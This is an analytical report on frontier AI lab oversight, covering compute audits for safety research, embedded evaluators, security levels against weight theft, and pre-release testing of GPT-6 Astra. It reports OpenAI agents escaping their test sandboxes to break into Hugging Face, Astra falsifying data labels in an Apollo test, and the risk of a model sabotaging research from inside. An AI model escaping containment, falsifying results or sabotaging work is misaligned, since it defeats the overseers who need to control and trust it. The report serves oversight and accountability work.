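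The merger also makes it harder to track how many people and how much compute go to safety. A separate safety team's headcount and compute budget give a rough measure, though they miss safety work done elsewhere. When researchers on one team do both safety and other work, anyone measuring safety's share has to sort the work project by project.

### An audit in four steps

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes a way to do that sorting. The system is meant to check that labs are keeping an agreement to slow AI development, under which they would do less research that makes models more capable and use the chips for other things, such as serving customers. The same records could also help outsiders estimate how much compute goes to safety.

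**1. Log the work.** The company keeps a database of all its compute, recording the chip-hours each job used, the type of chip and the time. Further details depend on the kind of job:

- Research entries name the owner, code and datasets, and link to the agent that started the job and to anything the job started.
- Entries for customers' queries record the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the exchange feeds into training. They include a transcript unless the company has agreed not to keep one.
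- Entries for internal use of a model link to any research jobs that the model launched.
- Monitoring entries link to the work being monitored.

These links matter because agents can start jobs themselves. A staff member might ask one agent for help, and that agent might launch experiments and other agents. Without the links, an auditor would have trouble finding out why an experiment that used a lot of computing power was run.

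**2. Classify it.** The company first converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. If a lab has 100 old chips and 100 new ones that are three times as fast, a safety team using ten old chips has 5% of the chips but only 2.5% of the processing capacity. A simple chip count would hide the problem Superalignment researchers complained about, that their chips were the worst.

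People and AI classifiers then separate capabilities research from everything else. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capability as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety. They admit that the boundary is hard to define and has many edge cases. For their purpose, an imperfect boundary is good enough as long as a company can't put work that greatly advances capability in the other category.

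The example log contains a typical difficult case, a research job that runs a script called "evals.py" on a set of reinforcement-learning environments. The job might test whether a model behaves dangerously, or it might measure progress on tasks that the developers want the next model to do better. The script's name isn't enough to tell which. Last, the company estimates how much compute is idle, including spare machines, downtime and new racks that it hasn't started using.

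In the third step, the company publishes its compute allocation, perhaps every two weeks. It also publishes its method, the ratios it used to compare chips, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimated error rate. Readers get descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly selected projects outside capabilities research, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used.

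A sample of 30 can reveal fairly small amounts of misclassification. If a tenth of the compute in this category belongs under capabilities, the chance that at least one of 30 independent draws comes from that tenth is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If only 2% is misclassified, the chance falls to about 45%. But readers would still have to recognise the problem from the description, so it matters who writes the descriptions and whether an auditor checks them against the code.

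Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these reports where false statements have consequences. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and moving as soon as possible to financial disclosures or dedicated regulations with serious penalties. They expect this to make companies check their figures more carefully, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they weren't publishing something false.

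**4. Verify it.** A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

### Four figures for the same safety work

Dean and Larsen illustrate the second step with an invented company. It uses its compute as follows:

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer queries that feed into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
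| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

If all the "other research" is safety research, the company could honestly report four different figures for safety's share of compute, depending on whether it counts the classifiers as safety work and whether it divides by all its compute or only by research compute. When the classifiers count as safety work, the last column also includes them in the research total.

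| What counts as safety | Share of all compute | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Other research only | 4 ÷ 100 = 4% | 4 ÷ 68 = 5.9% |
| Other research and classifiers | 8 ÷ 100 = 8% | 8 ÷ 72 = 11.1% |

The largest figure is almost three times the smallest, though the company uses its chips the same way in each case. The 5.9% figure is the closest comparison to Anthropic's 6% because both use the same kind of total. A rival that divided its compute exactly as this invented company does could announce 11.1% and appear to be doing nearly twice as much as Anthropic. The misuse classifiers do reduce harm, and a lab has good reason to mention them, but it should report them separately.

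The 4% counts all other research as safety research, which could make the estimate too high. Dean and Larsen define the category by its minimal effect on capability, so it could include research that has nothing to do with safety. The estimate could also be too low, because the category excludes safety research that improves capability as a side effect. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might make the model both safer and more useful.

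### How a company could misreport

Dean and Larsen identify seven "attacks" that could defeat the audit. In their diagram, five occur during logging and two occur later, when the company processes the logs for publication. Of the seven, they single out using external compute and misclassifying capabilities work.

In the first, a lab could report every job on the chips in its database while running some of its research on chips the database leaves out. The second only requires the lab to count an unclear project as safety research. If the invented company relabelled 4 percentage points of its computing power from capabilities research to safety research, its apparent safety share would double from 4% to 8%. That is only a sixteenth of its capabilities research, and managers might find plenty of projects with some plausible benefit to safety.

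Dean and Larsen stress that this can happen without anyone lying. Once a company has a target, its staff may start choosing whichever accounting makes the target easier to meet. Dean and Larsen therefore recommend that each report state explicitly that the company isn't doing either of these things. Executives could still deliberately deceive the auditor, or employees could hide work from the executives.

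By their own assessment, the basic version of the audit isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. This would be accurate enough for the large changes they have in mind. In their example, slowing down cuts capabilities research from 66% of compute to 20%, a difference of 46 percentage points. (The 66% matches the 64% above plus the customer queries that feed into training.)

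The same error could make an estimate of safety research almost useless. Six per cent of all compute is more than the 4% the invented company uses for other research, and even 6% of its capabilities research would be 3.8% of its total compute. An audit might prove that a lab had slowed down but not show whether it used 2% or 8% of its compute for safety.

Other proposals avoid some of this sorting. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests starting with a temporary ban on improving frontier models. For example, companies might have to use all their compute to run models instead of developing them, which would be relatively simple to enforce. The group also describes an arrangement in which auditors check how companies allocate their compute, and companies publish all code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions.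 Publishing the work would make it harder to pass off capabilities research as safety research, since rivals could copy anything useful. But some safety work is dangerous to publish, such as tests of whether a model can help make weapons, so the arrangement would depend on how narrowly the group drew its exceptions.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Someone independent also needs access to the records. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its internal risk assessment teams'. The evaluators are to monitor measures such as the compute share, verify safety practices and report incidents.

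Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Under the terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to examiners who work inside banks. The access may be similar, but bank examiners have legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

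OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each works within a scope agreed with the company, so an assessor allowed to study only a model's behaviour, for instance, can't confirm how many chips the safety researchers received.

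On 5 November, METR published the findings of a months-long investigation into how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop the trend.

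Inside access seems to have made a real difference. According to thezvi, Anthropic's unreleased models made it much harder to argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its usual rate. Someone looking only at the public models could still argue this. The result also surprised METR's team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration, thezvi noted.

METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk from the public version of the report. thezvi adds that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can see METR's conclusion that nothing obvious will slow the trend but not the reasoning behind it. Anthropic said the material could help other developers speed up, which is plausible because a detailed account of what makes AI research faster would be useful to a rival.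 But readers have to trust METR's conclusions without being able to check some of the most important evidence for them.

Despite the redactions, METR published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and judged that it had understated the acceleration. It questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, and after reading METR's report, she thought the company had already crossed it. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

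An evaluator could check Anthropic's 6% without publishing sensitive details. The percentage would help rivals very little, although descriptions of the projects behind it might help them more. METR could inspect the job records, draw its own sample of projects, and report how often it disagreed with Anthropic's classification. Anthropic could redact the project names without hiding that result. OpenAI's assessors could run the same check only if their agreed scope includes compute records.

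## Do the teams that protect the labs' own systems get what they need?

OpenAI promised its safety researchers 20% of its computing power, but no frontier lab appears to have made a comparable promise to its security team. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of their security work, which list tools and procedures but give no headcount, budget or share of compute. Most of what outsiders know about whether these teams get what they need comes from employees who spoke to reporters, and nearly all of them worked at OpenAI.

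### Staff, money and chips

OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) is a fair example of what a lab will publish. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most work as well as people can.) OpenAI wrote that it was expanding its security programme and looking for engineers, but didn't say how many it had or wanted. The numbers it gave were about outsiders' work. It had funded 28 cybersecurity research projects in two years, and it raised its top reward for reporting a flaw from $20,000 to $100,000. It had also brought in SpecterOps, a security company, to run continuous simulated attacks on its systems.

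Anthropic has published more detail about its methods. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) still lists 17 planned security measures from October 2024, which it describes as non-binding. It planned to build an in-house team with experience of insider risk and state-backed hackers, sweep its premises for surveillance equipment, and plant fake model weights that would reveal an intruder. It gave no staffing figures for these plans.

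The public staffing numbers are for transfers made under pressure, such as Anthropic's move of about 150 product engineers in August 2026. In the same month, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to its security infrastructure, according to one anonymous source in a Reuters investigation that The Indian Express carried in November. The fraction is hard to interpret without knowing how many production engineers OpenAI had. Two sources said Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, had taken charge of the effort. He can presumably move engineers more easily than a security chief could, but he is also responsible for shipping products.

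Headcount is becoming a poorer measure because AI now does part of the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that AI systems at OpenAI triage almost all security alerts before a human analyst sees them, and that models search the company's systems for routes an attacker could take. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that one of its products found 13 security problems on his personal website in about 15 minutes and spent another hour addressing them. A lab's network is far more complex than a personal website, but if the method works at scale, security teams will need chips as well as people, and will have to compete with the rest of the company for those chips.

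### Warnings inside OpenAI

Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that employees had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The employees took these concerns to top executives and the board. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

Their main complaint was that too many people had access to sensitive information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo", so anyone who could open it could read the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own jobs. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub, a code-sharing service, and Slack, a messaging service. The monorepo's size may once have protected it, because an intruder would have struggled to find anything useful, but AI agents can now read through that much material.

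The other complaint concerned the tools that researchers use to stress-test new models, including sandboxes. Three people said that employees often modified these tools for their own work, that the changes were not always checked for security problems, and that OpenAI did not review the tools regularly. Tools of this kind are supposed to contain OpenAI's agents, which escaped in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. The agents combined several weaknesses to do this, including previously unknown flaws and credentials leaked online. It isn't clear whether an unreviewed change to a tool was one of those weaknesses.

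OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain model weights. It also said it has restricted access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly. The five people are anonymous, and satisfied employees rarely talk to reporters, but the access restrictions and tool reviews OpenAI described fit their account of how things used to be.

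The point about weights answers only part of the complaint, because someone who reads the code and research notes may learn how to build a similar model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, identifies 44 ways to attack a lab's technical know-how, which is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. It warns that even a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it.

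An arrest in October 2026 illustrated that warning. The Justice Department announced on 13 October that federal agents had arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with installing an audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture, and he had used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and work out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that Alfozan had pleaded not guilty.

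Several former employees told Reuters that the discovery of the recorder did not surprise them. OpenAI, by contrast, says its recent actions show its security programme "doing its job". Both reactions are reasonable. OpenAI did find the recorder, which counts in its favour. But if the filing is right, an engineer could use a company tool to research his own executives' movements, which is very close to what employees had complained about.

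*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times article, gives more direct evidence about which takes priority when security and speed conflict. It reports that months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures. The reporters saw the messages, so this account depends less on memory than the complaints about the monorepo do.

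Employees also told the newspaper that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. A spokesman replied that OpenAI took all security concerns seriously but recognised "a need to move faster". Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, blames competition. He wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from hostile states.

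In early November, after Reuters had asked it for comment, OpenAI announced that it was planning its next "internal security sprint", according to a post reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. Its partner in the sprint is Cathedral Systems, the startup that had just broken into some of Anthropic's systems. OpenAI did not say how many people would take part or how long it would last. It also more than quadrupled its rewards for reports of critical flaws.

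Reporters have examined OpenAI much more closely than its rivals, so the record may make OpenAI look unusually bad. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee charged with stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI documents on behalf of China. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, told The New York Times that OpenAI had "very bad security" but that other AI companies were not much better.

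### Security levels and the attackers they should stop

How much security a lab needs depends on who is trying to break in. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the strongest attacker that a lab could probably stop. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 also needs everything in SL1 and SL2. RAND interviewed about 30 experts, including senior security staff from frontier AI companies, and catalogued 38 ways to steal a model's weights.

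| Level | Attackers the lab can probably stop | Examples of what the lab needs |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Weights kept only on servers, a bug bounty, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the lab's own insiders | An insider-threat programme, sweeps for unauthorised devices, two independent layers of defence |
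| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Occasional integrity tests of employees, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight independent layers |

RAND named the attacker first because a list of precautions can look impressive and still leave a way in. If a lab encrypts its weights and guards its data centre but a researcher keeps a second copy somewhere less secure, a thief will take the second copy. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, said labs sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND's benchmark rules this out from SL2 upwards.

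At SL2, RAND asks for qualified security staff to be available at all times, and at SL3 it asks for experience with sophisticated, persistent attackers. At SL4, the team must have the power to refuse to compromise on security when other parts of the company want it to. RAND gives no target for the size of the team. If OpenAI's executives set aside a security warning to keep to a release schedule, as The New York Times reported, the company did not meet the SL4 condition in 2026.

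The higher levels also slow down the rest of the company, which makes them hard to adopt when it is racing competitors. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about what the top two levels require and whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Some thought that a lab could not secure its weights without reducing the number of people who have access to them to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Work on it has continued, and a first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026.

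OpenAI's safety framework ties stronger protection to a model's capabilities. OpenAI eventually rated Astra a "critical" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's policy also used to link capabilities to particular attackers, much as RAND does, so outsiders could see exactly what changed when Anthropic removed some attackers from the list.

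### Anthropic's change to ASL-3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) divided safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model needed the ASL-3 security standard if it could significantly help people with basic technical training build and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against non-state attackers trying to steal the model's weights. Anthropic left protection against theft by states to ASL-4, which it had not yet written in detail.

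On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the group of attackers that ASL-3 covered. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders. It now excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders with no state behind them. Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic announced that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 (date from Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

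Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" to a footnote and published its reasons. It argued that the danger with weapons comes from large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards. That is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a method of prompting that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they add little to the risk. With automated research, Anthropic was worried about a model sabotaging the company's work from inside, which it could do without being stolen.

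Critics thought the change was larger than Anthropic admitted. The exclusion covered employees with access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic had not said how many people that was, and it could have been much of the technical staff. The critics also pointed out that criminals often break in through an employee's account, so a lab that cannot stop a capable employee may struggle to stop a gang using that employee's login. RAND had also written in 2024 that defences against insiders reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as them. RAND's definition of SL3 covers both criminal syndicates and insiders, so the revised ASL-3 fell somewhat short of it.

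The critics also objected to the timing. They argued that Anthropic had little reason to lower the old standard a week before the release if it already met it. They suspected that Anthropic fell short of that standard and would have broken its own policy without the change. They acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary protections that met the old standard but cost too much to keep.

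Anthropic presented the launch as a precaution, saying it had chosen ASL-3 for Opus 4 before it was sure the model needed it so that it could develop and refine the protections early. This does not fully answer the criticism, because the 2025 policy required ASL-3 whenever Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below the threshold. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the company would have met the old standard on 22 May, though an auditor's report on its security that week could have settled the question.

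Anthropic's argument about weapons is fair, since a jailbreak that spreads online can reach far more people than one thief. Its argument about automated research is weaker, because a model that can do a researcher's job is worth stealing for that reason alone, and the thief might be a rival developer with fewer safeguards.

### The rule since 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic will "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections. The baseline is the protections it announced in May 2025, after it had excluded sophisticated insiders, so that exclusion appears to carry over.

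The stricter targets are in the recommendations. Anthropic thinks a developer would probably need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could help design novel chemical or biological weapons, or could automate AI research. For automated research, it adds that even malicious employees with the highest level of access should not be able to do much to cause a catastrophe, and that the necessary controls should cover the chief executive. This is a much higher standard than the one Anthropic relaxed in 2025, but the company says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

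Anthropic makes a firmer commitment in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match them or wait until it can. Neither situation covers the more likely case, in which several labs are close together and some have weak security.

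The change began to matter in practice in November 2026, when Anthropic said it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Under the 2025 policy, a model that caused a dramatic acceleration would have required at least ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by states. The two thresholds are similar, though Anthropic has reworded the definition several times. Under the 2026 policy, the company's own plan is to fund and complete "moonshot" research into defences against the world's best-resourced attackers, to log all critical AI development work, and to have AI analyse the logs for threats. Anthropic had launched the moonshot projects by April. They may produce better security than the old rule would have, but the research could meet its goals while a state could still steal the model weights.

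Anthropic argues that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace. The research organisation GovAI partly agrees. It wrote in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. It liked the new risk reports and published safety goals but noted that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

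### Scoring the promise to protect model weights

The 2023 White House commitments also included protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined what 16 signatories had published about fulfilling their commitments.

They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using excerpts from the commitments, and looked for evidence in material the companies had released by 31 December 2024. They ignored leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. The two agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

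The average company scored 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, the lowest of the eight commitments. That score covered three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

| Company | All 30 indicators | Protecting model weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 2 of 3 |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 2 of 3 |
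| Google | 76.7% | 1 of 3 |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 2 of 3 |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 1 of 3 |
| Meta | 66.7% | 0 of 3 |
| The other ten, on average | 40.7% | 0 of 3 |

The single points for Google and Amazon follow from the other scores, because Wang and colleagues name the three leaders and the eleven companies with nothing. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9% in one place, which does not fit the scores.)

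A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company could have bad security or could just not have published what it does. The companies had not promised to publish anything about how they protect their weights, and too much detail would help attackers. Some of the sixteen companies barely develop models, so the commitment doesn't suit them well. The scores are also two years old and predate OpenAI's 2025 account of its security programme and Anthropic's move to ASL-3.

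Anthropic was the only company with public evidence of an insider-risk programme, but five months later it excluded its most capable insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 standard. OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, received no point for such a programme. Only Google and Inflection met a separate indicator for empowering the trust and safety team, which deals with misuse of a company's products. To meet it, a company had to identify the team publicly and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

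Wang and colleagues accept that security needs some secrecy, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights. The others could therefore probably disclose more without putting their weights at risk. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on what they have done about each commitment, for example six months after making it. A lab could include the size of its security team and whether that team can stop a release, since neither would be much help to someone trying to steal the weights.

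## Are safety assessments finished before a model is released?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, before one outside group could finish testing it. Another group had only three days for its tests. OpenAI published the system card on the day of the release, whereas in 2024 it took 87 days to publish one for GPT-4o.

Three intervals matter here. The first, from the start of testing to release, limits how much a lab can learn before deciding whether to release the model. The second runs from release to publication of the system card, and until it ends, customers are using a model whose test results they can't read. The third runs from release to any review that outsiders publish independently. A lab can do well on one interval and badly on another. For example, a system card published on release day may describe only one week of testing.

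### What an assessment contains

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The procedure has four steps:

1. Staff run automated tests of dangerous capabilities. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or attacks by human experts.
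3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends release, further tests or stronger safeguards to management, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Interpreting the test results takes time. On one test of 60 questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, well below the 80% that would suggest a dangerous level of skill. But Astra had refused to answer many questions. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, to avoid underestimating the model, the score rose to 90%.

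OpenAI's framework doesn't guarantee outsiders a part in safety assessments. If OpenAI thinks a model needs deeper testing, it will work with independent evaluators "when available and feasible". If a tight launch schedule made outside testing unfeasible, OpenAI could skip it without breaking this rule.

### Why a short or late assessment matters

If a lab releases a model before finishing its tests and nothing bad happens, the lab was lucky. The people who approved the release didn't know what the remaining tests would have shown, and they may take the good outcome as a reason to test less next time.

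Tests with few runs can easily miss rare behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises a test in which Apollo Research asked Astra to label data for a simulated research project. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, the chance of seeing no falsified labels would have been 0.9983¹⁰⁰, or about 84%.

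Some tests are also slow. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser without their help. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official version. The two attempts took 41 hours, more than half of a three-day testing window, and the experts also needed time to work out what was wrong with the first.

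The case for faster testing is reasonable. OpenAI argued in its 2025 framework that it was releasing better models more often, so it needed automated tests that could keep pace, with occasional deeper studies to check them. Safeguards and tests built for one model can often be reused for the next, especially if the two are similar, but reuse works worst when the new model can do something the old one couldn't.

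### The record from GPT-4 to Grok 4

The first known dispute concerns tests run before GPT-4's release in March 2023. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to review major releases. In June 2024 The New York Times reported a claim by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022, using an early GPT-4, without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used OpenAI's models, but later confirmed that some had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

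The second dispute is about what Altman told OpenAI's directors. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that, in the winter of 2022, Altman had told them the joint safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for evidence and found that it had approved only one. OpenAI said in 2024 that an outside review had found the directors did not fire Altman over concerns about product safety, but that doesn't settle whether the safety board had approved all three additions.

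The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a May launch date, and that staff received invitations to the launch party before the tests had shown whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said a week had been enough to do the work but was not the best way to do it.

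In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its latest models, down from months. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers had less than a week for the newer model o3. According to The Decoder, Johannes Heidecke, who then led OpenAI's preparedness work, said that automation had helped the company find "a good balance". Automation saves time on tests that have already been designed, but it helps less with dangers that take a person two months to notice.

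Other complaints that year were about missing reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, explaining that this was an experimental release and that a card would come when the model was generally available. It published a short one on 16 April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and told TechCrunch that it would not publish a card, because the model was not at the frontier. The next day, it updated its framework, and The Decoder reported that it planned to publish its findings with each new model. GPT-4.1 shows how much such a plan depends on which models a company counts. (The card published with a later model, GPT-5.4, covered the Thinking version but not the Pro version.)

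xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no card, which drew public criticism from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. If so, it had finished at least part of the work and readers were waiting only for the results, which came in August.

| Model | Released | Report published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
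| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | None |

Google's explanation is partly reasonable, since companies do use experimental releases to find problems. But the public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a model's risks depend on what it can do and who can use it, whatever the company calls the release.

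### Why OpenAI rated Astra "Critical"

OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later. OpenAI had already been building safeguards for weeks, as its framework requires once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, so the two-day gap is less alarming than it looks. However, outsiders had very little time to react to the news that OpenAI was about to release its first Critical model.

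The evidence for the rating was strong, though not all of it was reliable. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, but OpenAI suspected that it had partly relied on memory. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed too recently for Astra to have learned about them. Astra did much better than its predecessor on this test and also used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert-led trials, it took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

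Irregular, an outside security firm, found somewhat less capability. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top tier. OpenAI could have cited that result to avoid the Critical label but did not.

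### What the rating required

If a model is rated Critical for cybersecurity, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that such a model needs.

| What the framework provided for | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Halt development until it had specified Critical-level safeguards | Paused some training, and let Astra work continue where it met stricter rules |
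| Protect the model during development | Encrypted saved copies, isolated the systems that ran them, and monitored every use of Astra with tools |
| Reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently before release | Trained Astra to refuse more attacks, added filters and monitoring, and restricted its strongest cyber abilities |
| Publish the tests, results and reasons for release | Published a system card on release day |
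| Update the framework before any model became Critical | Was still rewriting it on 18 August |

It is debatable whether the first row amounts to compliance. OpenAI never described a complete halt. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that some Astra training and testing met its new requirements, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused. The rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards, so work could properly resume once it had written the requirements down. OpenAI said it had defined them "over the subsequent weeks" after the Hugging Face breach, but gave no date. It also had only preliminary evidence on 7 August, and the framework is less clear about what OpenAI must do for a suspected Critical model.

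The last row shows a clearer miss, though of an expectation rather than a promise. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the document still dated back to 2023 on 18 August, when OpenAI already suspected that Astra was Critical. OpenAI was therefore still working out how to handle a Critical model when it may already have had one.

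OpenAI could have released Astra under its 2023 rule too, if it had judged that the safeguards brought the risk down to "medium". That rule allowed OpenAI to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below, but the score measured the risk left after safeguards, whereas the Critical label describes what Astra can do before them. OpenAI dropped the rule in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the change split safety experts. Under both versions, the decision depends on how well the safeguards work, which OpenAI judges itself.

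### The safeguards at release

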